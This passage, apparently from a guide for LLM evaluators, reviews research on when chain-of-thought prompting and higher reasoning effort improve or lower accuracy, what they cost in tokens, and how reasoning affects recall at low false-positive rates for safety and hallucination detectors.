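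To find where CoT helps within MMLU, the paper separated out the cases in which the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. These accounted for up to 95 percent of the total improvement from CoT. This result shows that CoT helps with calculation, but the equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance when to use CoT, because in many cases it may appear only in the reply, after the model has generated the reasoning.

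CoT could help with calculation by helping a model plan a solution or by helping it carry out the plan. To separate these effects, the paper's experiments had models first write a plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an external program ran it.

On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from working through the steps in writing, which supports the idea that the text stores intermediate results. An external program did better still in most cases, because it doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. An evaluator who wants to detect inconsistent dates could have a model extract the dates and leave the subtraction to a program.

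A single detection task can include both arithmetic and factual recall. Chain-of-thought prompting would probably help more with checking the length of Victoria's reign, which involves arithmetic, than with checking the year of her wedding, which mainly involves recalling a fact.

### What later tests confirm and change

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (August 2026) found that CoT still helped much more in mathematics than in other subjects. It tested three models on 800 questions from each of four benchmarks. CoT raised average accuracy by 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, but by only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

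The paper predicted that CoT would lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where questions seldom need a long series of steps. When answers were extracted correctly, CoT didn't lower any of the six scores. For tasks like these, CoT's main drawback is that it uses more tokens.

CoT's effect on programming was less predictable. On HumanEval, which asks models to write short programs, CoT raised scores by an average of 1.2 points, but one model lost 28.7 points while the other two gained 9.1 and 23.2.

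Whether CoT helps with mathematics also depends on the model. In *Token Signature*, Liu, Xu and Li (2025) tested several models on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. CoT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 20.7 to 88.5 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 98.0 to 93.5 percent. GPT-4o apparently didn't need to write out such short calculations. On the harder GSM8K problems, CoT raised its accuracy from 53.9 to 85.1 percent. A task's subject is therefore only a rough guide to whether CoT will help. CoT helps when a problem needs more steps than the model can do without writing them down.

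All these gains are relative to answers without reasoning. Against a default prompt, as Meincke and colleagues found, most of CoT's advantage disappears.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, still recommends CoT mainly for symbolic and multi-step tasks. It also warns that written reasoning can be counterproductive when a task relies on implicit cognition, where people recognize patterns they can't explain.

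### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

The warning about implicit cognition comes from *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024). They used psychology to look for cases where CoT fails, choosing six tasks on which thinking in words makes people perform worse. They expected CoT to harm models only where the cause of the human failure also applied to models, which they thought was true of three of the six.

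The first of these is close to error detection. A model sees 15 made-up words that follow hidden rules about letter order, then decides whether a new word follows them. Half the new words do, and the rest have one wrong letter. People often recognize valid words without being able to state the rules, and some studies found that people did worse when told to look for rules. The test had 4,400 problems based on 100 sets of rules.

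In a face-matching task, the model saw one face and had to find the same person among five images. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of features such as age, eye color and hair. The small remaining differences are hard to put into words, and people who describe a face become worse at recognizing it.

The last of the three was a learning task. The model labeled ten vehicles, received feedback, and went through the list again until it had labeled them all correctly, up to 15 passes. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique color, so the model could remember the label for each color. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and struggle with the exceptions.

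The table shows results without CoT first and with CoT second. For the vehicles, a lower number is better.

| Model | Hidden rules, accuracy | Face matching, accuracy | Vehicles, passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | Not tested |

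Chain-of-thought prompting lowered performance in every case except Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hidden rules, where the small gain could be due to chance. Four Llama models also lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points on the hidden rules.

Liu and colleagues report their largest gap, 36.3 points, on a subset of 440 hidden-rule problems, where the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent and GPT-4o without CoT scored 94.0 percent. Since these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o's own score fell by 31.5 points, to 62.5 percent, when it used CoT.

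The problem was clearest in the vehicle task. Without CoT, GPT-4o usually got all ten labels right by the second or third pass. With CoT, it plateaued at about eight, even though the correct labels were already in its prompt. A model would get the same score by following the 80 percent rule and ignoring the exceptions.

On the other three tasks, CoT had mixed effects. In the first, models judged whether two statements, such as "If A, then always B" and "A, but not B", contradicted each other. On one set of sentences, CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 percent, which is close to guessing, to 93.9 percent, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2 percent. The second task involved two cups of different sizes, one empty and one holding water. Models judged how much water to put in the empty cup so that the water in both would reach the rim at the same tilt angle, and CoT made no significant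 difference. In the third, models chose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. CoT helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt Llama 3.1 70B, which often reasoned without giving an answer.

Liu and colleagues later compared their 50 results with 378 from *To CoT or not to CoT* and found more and larger losses in their own. This supports using psychology to find tasks where CoT is risky. It doesn't show how common such tasks are, because Liu and colleagues chose the six tasks for their known effects on people.

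The comparison with people also has limits. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the explanation for the hidden-rule losses only partly extends to tests of unconscious social bias. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant but hurt them on some questions about everyday physics, where their first answer was sometimes right.

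In detection tasks, chain-of-thought prompting is probably riskiest when the evidence is a pattern that is hard to put into words, such as a slight change in writing style or an image that looks subtly wrong. Evaluators should test a direct-answer prompt on such tasks before asking the model to reason.

### How short the reasoning can be

When CoT does help, an evaluator can often get most of the gain with far fewer tokens. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on three sets of 500 mathematics problems. Most of the prompts told the model to shorten its reasoning, for example by limiting the number of words or leaving out spaces. These are some of the results on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, with accuracy followed by average output tokens:

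| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75%, 326 | 76%, 311 | 74%, 363 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
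| Only use bullet points | 75%, 185 | 76%, 167 | 70%, 194 |

For GPT-4o, switching from a bare answer to ungrammatical reasoning raised accuracy by 37 points and used 179 more tokens, or about 5 tokens per point. Switching from there to ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by only 2 more points and used another 397 tokens, or about 200 per point. With 500 questions, that 2-point gain could be due to chance.

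Lee and colleagues conclude that prompts can shorten reasoning by up to about 60 percent without losing much accuracy. When told to use only numbers or equations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 60 percent less reasoning and scored about 4 points lower. But the best instruction depends on the model. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 11 points, and the model scored higher with fewer tokens when told to use bullet points. "Be concise" was the safest of the short instructions in the table, as no model lost more than 3 points, but it reduced tokens by only 20 to 30 percent.

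### A minimum length for each question

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, most of the 31 prompts fell close to a single curve. They explain this with the idea that each question has a token complexity, the minimum number of output tokens a particular model needs to answer it correctly. If τ is the token complexity of a question and t is the length of a reply, then:

the answer is correct if t ≥ τ, and wrong if t < τ

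On one MATH-500 problem, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token complexity was about 53. For all but two of the 31 prompts, replies longer than this were correct and shorter ones were wrong, regardless of how the prompt told the model to write.

Lee and colleagues estimated τ for each question by choosing the threshold that best separated correct replies from wrong ones. These thresholds classified between 90 and 97 percent of replies correctly, depending on the model and dataset.

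That figure overstates the support for the theory, because each threshold was fitted and tested on the same replies. Some questions are also so easy that almost any reply is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with 29 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero, which predicts that every reply is correct, classifies 94 percent of the replies correctly even if length has no effect.

Wang and Reid found that content matters and length doesn't. This seems to conflict with the theory because the two studies vary length in different ways. Wang and Reid compared replies that followed the same plan and had room for all its steps, while the shortest prompts used by Lee and colleagues left no room for the steps. A reply must be long enough to hold the necessary steps, but making it longer doesn't help unless the extra text does something useful. Lee and colleagues agree that a reply of blank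 space wouldn't work, however long it was.

Token complexity also gives an estimate of how many tokens an ideal prompt could save. Suppose three questions need 20, 60 and 220 tokens. Giving each question exactly what it needs would take 300 tokens, while allowing 220 tokens for each could take up to 660. With only 100 tokens in total, the best choice would be to answer the two easier questions and skip the hard one.

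By this method, GPT-4o could have reached its best accuracy with an average of 121 tokens instead of 586 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, and 24 instead of 266 on GSM8K. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to reach these averages, because neither the evaluator nor the model can predict exactly how many tokens a question needs. Asking GPT-4o to estimate the number and keep to it did slightly worse than telling it not to use proper grammar, and used more tokens.

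Lee and colleagues got closer to the limit by asking for a direct answer first and using CoT only if that answer was wrong. But this requires a reliable way to check the answer. Using an evaluation's answer key would inflate the score, since the model would get a second attempt only after a mistake. In a yes-or-no detection task, getting a second attempt would reveal the correct answer, because only one other answer is possible.

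All three datasets consist of mathematics problems, so it isn't clear how well the idea applies to detection. A model can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so some one-word replies would be correct by luck and make the estimated token complexity too low.

### Predicting whether CoT will help

An evaluator could save more tokens by knowing when to skip CoT. *Token Signature* describes a way to predict this from the start of a reply. The model receives only the question and begins to answer, and the method tracks the probability that the model gave to each of the first 50 tokens it wrote. If these probabilities tend to rise, the method predicts that CoT will help. If they tend to fall, it predicts that CoT won't help or will do harm.

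Liu, Xu and Li measure the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tokens, and d is the difference between a token's place in the reply and its place when the probabilities are ranked from lowest to highest. ρ is 1 if every probability is higher than the one before it, since all the differences are then zero, and −1 if every probability is lower than the one before it.

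The method predicts whether chain-of-thought prompting will produce a significant gain. In tests of four small open-weight models on 14 sets of questions, it was right in 89 percent of cases when it averaged the probabilities over all the questions in a set before measuring the trend. It was right in only 70 percent of cases when it measured the trend for each question separately and then averaged the results.

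A simpler rule, predicting a gain for every mathematics and logic set and no gain for the rest, would have been right in 45 of the 56 cases (80 percent), almost as many as the 50 the averaged method got right. The averaged method can pick up differences between models that a rule based on subject can't. On one set of logic questions, for instance, CoT helped both Llama models but hurt the other two.

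Liu, Xu and Li also used the trend to choose between CoT and a direct answer for each question, which they call Dynamic CoT. They first trained a simple classifier on 50 questions from each set. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on two of the sets:

| Questions | CoT | Direct answer | Dynamic CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 66.6%, 213 tokens | 79.7%, 4 tokens | 79.9%, 4 tokens |
| GSM8K | 72.1%, 218 tokens | 8.3%, 5 tokens | 71.2%, 218 tokens |

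On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting used about 50 times as many tokens as direct answering and scored 13 points lower. Dynamic CoT avoided nearly all of those extra tokens. Across all the models and question sets, it used 39 percent fewer tokens than CoT, and its accuracy was usually close to that of CoT or direct answering, whichever was better.

The token counts suggest that Dynamic CoT chose direct answers for practically every StrategyQA question and CoT for practically every GSM8K question, so on these two sets it mainly identified which prompt suited the whole set. The averages can't include the tokens the model wrote to measure the trend, because the StrategyQA average of 4 is too low to include a 50-token sample. Including them would raise that average to as much as 54 tokens, still about a quarter of the number CoT uses.

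The StrategyQA result may not carry over to other models. CoT also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score, but it raised the scores of Mistral-7B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored only 55 percent with direct answers, far below the much smaller Llama models, so a problem with the answer format or scoring may have affected some of these results.

An evaluator with 50 labeled questions could also try both prompts on them. This would easily reveal a difference as large as the one on GSM8K, but it could miss the smaller difference on StrategyQA, because the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points if the two runs were independent. The averaged trend needs no labels, so an evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can measure it on every available question.

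## Reasoning models and effort settings

A reasoning model writes its reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it, so "Let's think step by step" adds little. In the Wharton study, asking for reasoning changed the average accuracy of three reasoning models by only about 3 percent in either direction. The evaluator's main control is now the length of the reasoning, adjusted through an effort setting or a token budget.

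### How a model learns to reason unasked

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the training method that DeepSeek published with its model R1. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes reasoning and then an answer. It earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a reward for using the required format. Training makes the model more likely to write replies that earn rewards.

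The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. DeepSeek tried rewarding the reasoning too, but this didn't help. The model still learned to work in steps, backtrack and correct its mistakes, presumably because replies that did so reached the right answer more often.

This reward also ignores length. A right answer earns the same after 200 tokens as after 20,000, so developers who want to control length have to train for it separately. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and used this reward:

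reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

The number α sets how much length matters. If α is 0.0003, a right answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7 instead of 1.

Most commercial models offer named levels instead of a target. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models, describes three levels that the user selects with a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. OpenAI trained the models to reason for longer, on average, at higher levels. A level doesn't fix the number of tokens, so a model may still write more for a hard question at low effort than for an easy one at high effort.

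A token budget limits reasoning more strictly. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the software can count reasoning tokens and, when they reach the budget, insert a sentence telling the model to stop and answer from its reasoning so far.

### The same label can mean different lengths

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max as the model's effort settings. Unlike GPT-5.4, the model has no "none" setting, so an evaluator can't use effort to get a baseline without reasoning. The model can write up to 128,000 tokens per reply, which would cost $6.40 at its output price.

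Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to its advice on effort if easy requests take too long. An evaluator with a slow detector should therefore try a lower effort setting before rewriting the prompt.

Effort labels aren't comparable between models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, GPT-5.6 Sol used 12 million output tokens at medium effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million at low effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 earned the same score at max effort on a later version of the index, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000.

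The same effort label can also mean different things in different versions of a model. At max effort, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. It scored 4 points higher, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from a better model and how much from longer reasoning.

### The cost of the last point

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for all five of Fable 5.1's effort settings. From low to max, output for the whole index rose 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and the score rose from 58 to 66. This is an average of about 16 million extra tokens per additional point.

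Cost rises steeply at the highest effort setting. On xhigh, the model scored 65 at $2.72 per task, an average of about 4 cents per point. On max, it scored 66 at $3.76, so the last point added $1.04, or 38 percent, to the cost of each task.

The published scores are whole numbers, so the real gap between 65 and 66 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. The last step therefore cost at least 52 cents per point, and possibly far more than $1.04. The index weights and combines different kinds of tests, so a one-point gain does not mean one more correct answer per hundred questions.

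Artificial Analysis has since changed those tests more than once, which makes scores from different versions impossible to compare. These are the results for the same model at max effort:

| Index version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | 66 | $3.76 |
| 4.3 | 53 | $7.63 |
| 5.0 | 49 | About $13 |

Fable 5.1 didn't get worse between these runs. For version 4.3, for example, Artificial Analysis introduced a harder set of tasks carried out through a computer terminal. (The last cost is an estimate. The cheapest setting costs $4.47 per task, and the most expensive costs about 2.9 times as much.)

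Effort settings can be compared within one version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives these scores for version 5.0:

| Effort | Score | Change from previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | |
| Medium | 43 | +5 |
| High | 47 | +4 |
| Xhigh | 50 | +3 |
| Max | 49 | −1 |

Going from low to xhigh added 12 points and raised the cost from $4.47 to $10.85 per task, or about 53 cents per point. Max cost roughly $2 more than xhigh and scored a point lower, though that drop is too small to show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. In version 4.3, both settings were on the accuracy-cost frontier, so max must still have scored at least slightly higher than xhigh.

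GPT-6 Astra's gains came at lower effort settings. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis measured 43 on low, 52 on medium, 55 on both high and xhigh, and 57 on max, so moving from low to medium accounted for 9 of the 14 points. Artificial Analysis lists the cost per task as $1.42 on low and $6.24 on max.

Astra's default effort setting is medium, so an evaluator who doesn't change it gets a score 5 points below the model's best. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports a 5-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort with GPT-6 Astra at its default would make that gain look about twice as large as it is.

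Switching models can save more money than lowering the effort setting. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15 percent of Astra's cost. Astra costs more than that even on low effort, where it scores 43.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page gives Anthropic's newer model a score of 65 in version 5.0.1, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The model scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on max, but it wrote about five times as many tokens (275 million) and cost $20.30 more per task, even though its token prices are lower.

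These curves can't be applied directly to detection because the index consists largely of long tasks in which a model uses tools. In such tasks, the model repeatedly rereads the record of its earlier steps, which becomes a large part of the bill. Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens during the test, about a hundred times as many as it wrote. A detector that reads one paragraph has almost no rereading cost, so if higher effort made it write 11 times as much, its cost would rise by nearly the same factor.

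### Wording still matters, but differently

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance. The company recommended that users describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without including examples.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that CoT prompts improved reasoning models' accuracy in most cases. It tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics problems, using direct, zero-shot CoT and few-shot CoT prompts. The larger models gained little on simple problems and much more on complex ones, while the smaller models showed the opposite pattern.

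The prompts also changed how many tokens the models used for reasoning. CoT prompts made reasoning length more controlled and, in some cases, removed about 90 percent of excessive reflection, in which a model repeatedly revisits completed work. A worked example may help by showing the model a solution that stops once it reaches an answer.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ge and colleagues found that one exemplar consistently worked better than several, which fits DeepSeek's warning about few-shot prompts. They also tested models much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. An evaluator could start with a plain task description and add one worked exemplar only if it improves results on labeled items.

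However, exemplars don't always shorten a reasoning model's output. In the money-laundering test, they lengthened it for all seven models, perhaps because they made the prompts much longer and contained little reasoning to imitate.

Asking for brevity has a more predictable effect. In a study of basic mathematics that compared matched models with and without reasoning training, ultra-concise prompts cut token use by 38 to 63 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points. For a reply that normally takes 1,000 tokens, that saves about 100 to 450 tokens per point lost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. At $50 per million output tokens, saving 450 tokens on each of 100 questions saves $2.25 in exchange for one more wrong answer.

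Asking for brevity in the prompt and lowering the effort setting both shorten the reasoning, so an evaluator should change only one at a time. Otherwise, either could have caused a drop in accuracy.

### When more thinking lowers the score

Scores on other tests also stop rising before the top setting. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7 percent on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test, on low effort, 82 on medium, 89.8 on high, 88.3 on xhigh and 88.4 on max. The rise from low to high is large, but the fall of 1.4 points from high to max could easily be chance. If each task were scored only as pass or fail, two independent runs would each need nearly 4,000 tasks to show that a gap this small was real.

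Higher settings can be poor value even when performance doesn't really fall. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task on high, $14.26 on xhigh and $17.79 on max. All three settings ranked above every other model in the comparison, so an evaluator who only needed to beat those models could have used high. Performance dropped much more at the lower settings. Opus 5 was rated 1,470 on medium and 1,223 on low, and on the standard Elo scale used in chess, a gap of that size means the higher-rated side wins about four times out of five.

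Stronger evidence of harm comes from tests designed to cause it. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions on which longer reasoning might mislead a model, then varied how long the models could reason. One question says that a person has an apple and an orange, gives an irrelevant probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but Claude models of the time were more likely to be distracted by the probability when they reasoned for longer.

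OpenAI's models resisted such distractions but relied too heavily on familiar ways of framing a problem. In other tasks, models shifted from sensible assumptions to misleading patterns in the data as they reasoned for longer. These models are old, and the researchers chose the tasks to make models fail, so the results show that extra reasoning can hurt performance but not how often it does. On *BrainBench*, extended thinking also hurt newer models' performance on some questions.

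A simple model shows why accuracy might peak at a moderate length. Suppose a reasoning model reaches an answer and then checks it repeatedly. Each check repairs a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If p is the accuracy before a check, the accuracy after it is:

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

With enough checks, accuracy settles at a ÷ (a + b), regardless of how accurate the first answer was. Checking therefore raises accuracy if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above.

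Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and half are easy. On hard questions, the model's first answer is right 30 percent of the time, and a check corrects 50 percent of wrong answers but makes 10 percent of right ones wrong. On easy questions, the first answer is right 99 percent of the time. A check makes only 3 percent of those right answers wrong. It also corrects only 10 percent of the wrong ones, because the few mistakes come from misunderstandings that the model tends to repeat.

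| Checks | Hard questions | Easy questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 99.0% | 64.5% |
| 1 | 62.0% | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.9% |

Average accuracy peaks at four checks because the test mixes hard and easy questions. As the number of checks increases, accuracy on hard questions rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on easy questions slowly falls. The best number of checks therefore depends on the mix. A test with only hard questions would show no peak, and one with only easy questions would have the highest accuracy with no checks.

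The example assumes that a model corrects and spoils answers at fixed rates, which real models don't do. But if accuracy levels off as effort increases, some items may still be improving while others get worse. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the same items at two effort settings and counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

### Why long answers are wrong more often

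Wrong answers from reasoning models are often longer than right ones. It is tempting to conclude that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, but hard questions draw long answers and are also easier to get wrong. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| | Short replies | Right | Long replies | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
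| Hard questions | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All questions | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 51 (51%) |

Long replies are correct more often than short ones on both easy and hard questions. Their overall accuracy is much lower only because most of them are replies to hard questions.

This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can lead an evaluator to the wrong policy. Long replies seem less reliable overall, so an evaluator might force every reply to be short. If the differences within each row come from length, this would lower accuracy from 40 to 30 percent on the 80 hard questions and from 95 to 90 percent on the 20 easy ones, for a total loss of nine correct answers.

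A token limit can also make longer replies less accurate, even when the questions are no harder. A reply that reaches the limit may contain no answer, and many scoring programs mark it wrong. These replies are also the longest in the test. If 50 of 1,000 replies are cut off before giving an answer and marked wrong, the longest 5 percent will have an accuracy of zero, even if the model would have answered correctly with more tokens. Evaluators should separate these replies from the rest before comparing lengths.

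Comparing several replies to the same question controls for question difficulty, but a model may still write more on an attempt that is already going badly. Wang and Reid therefore matched replies by plan.

A more direct test runs every question at two effort settings, or assigns the settings at random. The questions are then the same on average at both settings, so a reliable difference in accuracy must come from the setting. The evaluator has to compare the average over all questions at each setting, because sorting the replies by length afterward would again create groups with different questions.

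Length can still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause errors. In the example, sending the 100 long replies to a second model or a human reviewer would cover 49 of the 71 wrong answers.

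## What reasoning does to hits and false alarms in detection

Most of the gains described so far are in accuracy, which counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so two detectors can have the same accuracy and make very different mistakes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 925 clinical notes, 475 of which contained a medical error. With ten random exemplars in the prompt, GPT-4.1 classified 71.2 percent of the notes correctly and GPT-5 classified 71.1 percent correctly. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

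| Model | Flawed notes flagged, of 475 | Sound notes flagged, of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 320 (67%) | 110 (24%) |
| GPT-5 | 455 (96%) | 247 (55%) |

A hospital that needs to catch every error would prefer GPT-5, while one with few reviewers would prefer GPT-4.1. The two models are nearly tied in accuracy only because half the notes contain an error. If only 1 percent did, and each model's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 75 percent for GPT-4.1 and 46 percent for GPT-5.

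This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Scores and thresholds

A one-word verdict hides how close the decision was. If a model gives the word "Unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "Safe" a probability of 0.2, a program can turn them into a score:

score = P(Unsafe) ÷ (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe)) = 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

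By default, the detector flags a message when its score is above 0.5. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real cases. To compare two prompts fairly, an evaluator can set a separate threshold for each, so that both wrongly flag the same share of harmless messages, and then compare their recall, which is the share of real cases caught. Recall at 1% false positive rate (FPR) is the recall when the detector may flag at most 1% of harmless messages.

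Strict limits like this matter to services that screen every message, because a filter that blocks 10 percent of harmless requests would annoy many users, even if its accuracy looked good in a test.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, used this measure to test reasoning in two detection tasks. In the first, models judged whether a user's message or a model's reply was safe. This task produced nine sets of results from eight benchmarks. In the second, which used six datasets, models read a question, a supplied text and an answer, and judged whether the answer contained a hallucination.

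The tests covered standard models, reasoning models, and fine-tuned detectors. The standard models reasoned only when the prompt asked for it. The researchers stopped the reasoning models from reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. Developers had trained the fine-tuned detectors further on labeled examples of the task. In every case, the program let the model finish any reasoning, added the opening of the verdict, and read the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible labels.

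The table shows results averaged over the datasets, first without reasoning and then with it. The fine-tuned row covers two detectors built on Llama 3 8B, one for each task.

| Model | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% FPR | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
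| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 67.2% → 73.1% | 29.0% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| K2-Think (reasoning) | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (reasoning) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% |

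Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, including those with models left out of the table, but it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would usually have turned reasoning on, and a service with a strict limit on false alarms would then have caught fewer real cases.

Reasoning's disadvantage shrinks as the allowed false positive rate (FPR) rises. At 5% FPR, the fine-tuned hallucination detector had a recall of 60.5% with reasoning and 59.0% without. At 15% FPR, its recall was 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. The fine-tuned safety detector still did worse with reasoning at 5% FPR, with a recall of 46.0% compared with 62.6% without.

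Some of the accuracy gains also have little to do with better judgment. ROC area measures how well a detector ranks items, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of messages from OpenAI's moderation research, reasoning raised the fine-tuned safety detector's accuracy from 66.6 to 81.4 percent but lowered its ROC area from 0.950 to 0.921. The detector ranked the messages better without reasoning, but its threshold of 0.5 was poorly placed. Moving the threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without any reasoning tokens.

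That explanation doesn't fit the fine-tuned hallucination detector, whose average ROC area rose from 0.843 to 0.876 with reasoning. Its ranking improved overall but got worse among the highest scores, which are the only ones that matter under a strict limit on false alarms.

### 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe

Suppose the fine-tuned safety detector screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. If the average rates measured by Chegini and colleagues carry over, these are the results:

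| Setting | Hits, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 77 | 1,515 | 5% | 84.62% |
| Reasoning, 5% FPR | 46 | 495 | 9% | 94.51% |
| No reasoning, 5% FPR | 63 | 495 | 11% | 94.68% |
| Reasoning, 1% FPR | 14 | 99 | 12% | 98.15% |
| No reasoning, 1% FPR | 40 | 99 | 29% | 98.41% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 99.00% |

With reasoning and the default threshold, about 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, turning reasoning off nearly triples the number of hits, from 14 to 40, but changes accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Every setting also has lower accuracy than a detector that flags nothing.

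If reasoning averages 300 tokens per message at $40 per million output tokens, it costs $120 for the whole set, while one-word verdicts cost 40 cents. At 1% FPR, reasoning would cost $119.60 more and catch 26 fewer unsafe messages, so the direct answer dominates on both recall and cost.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Without reasoning, loosening the limit from 1 to 5 percent adds 23 hits and 396 false alarms, or about 17 false alarms per extra hit. This is worthwhile if missing an unsafe message is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

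Real traffic could give different results. The benchmarks contain a much larger share of unsafe messages than the 1% assumed here, and their harmless messages may be easier or harder to recognize than those a service receives. The researchers also measured recall at a 1% false positive rate separately for each dataset, while a service would probably use a single threshold for all its traffic.

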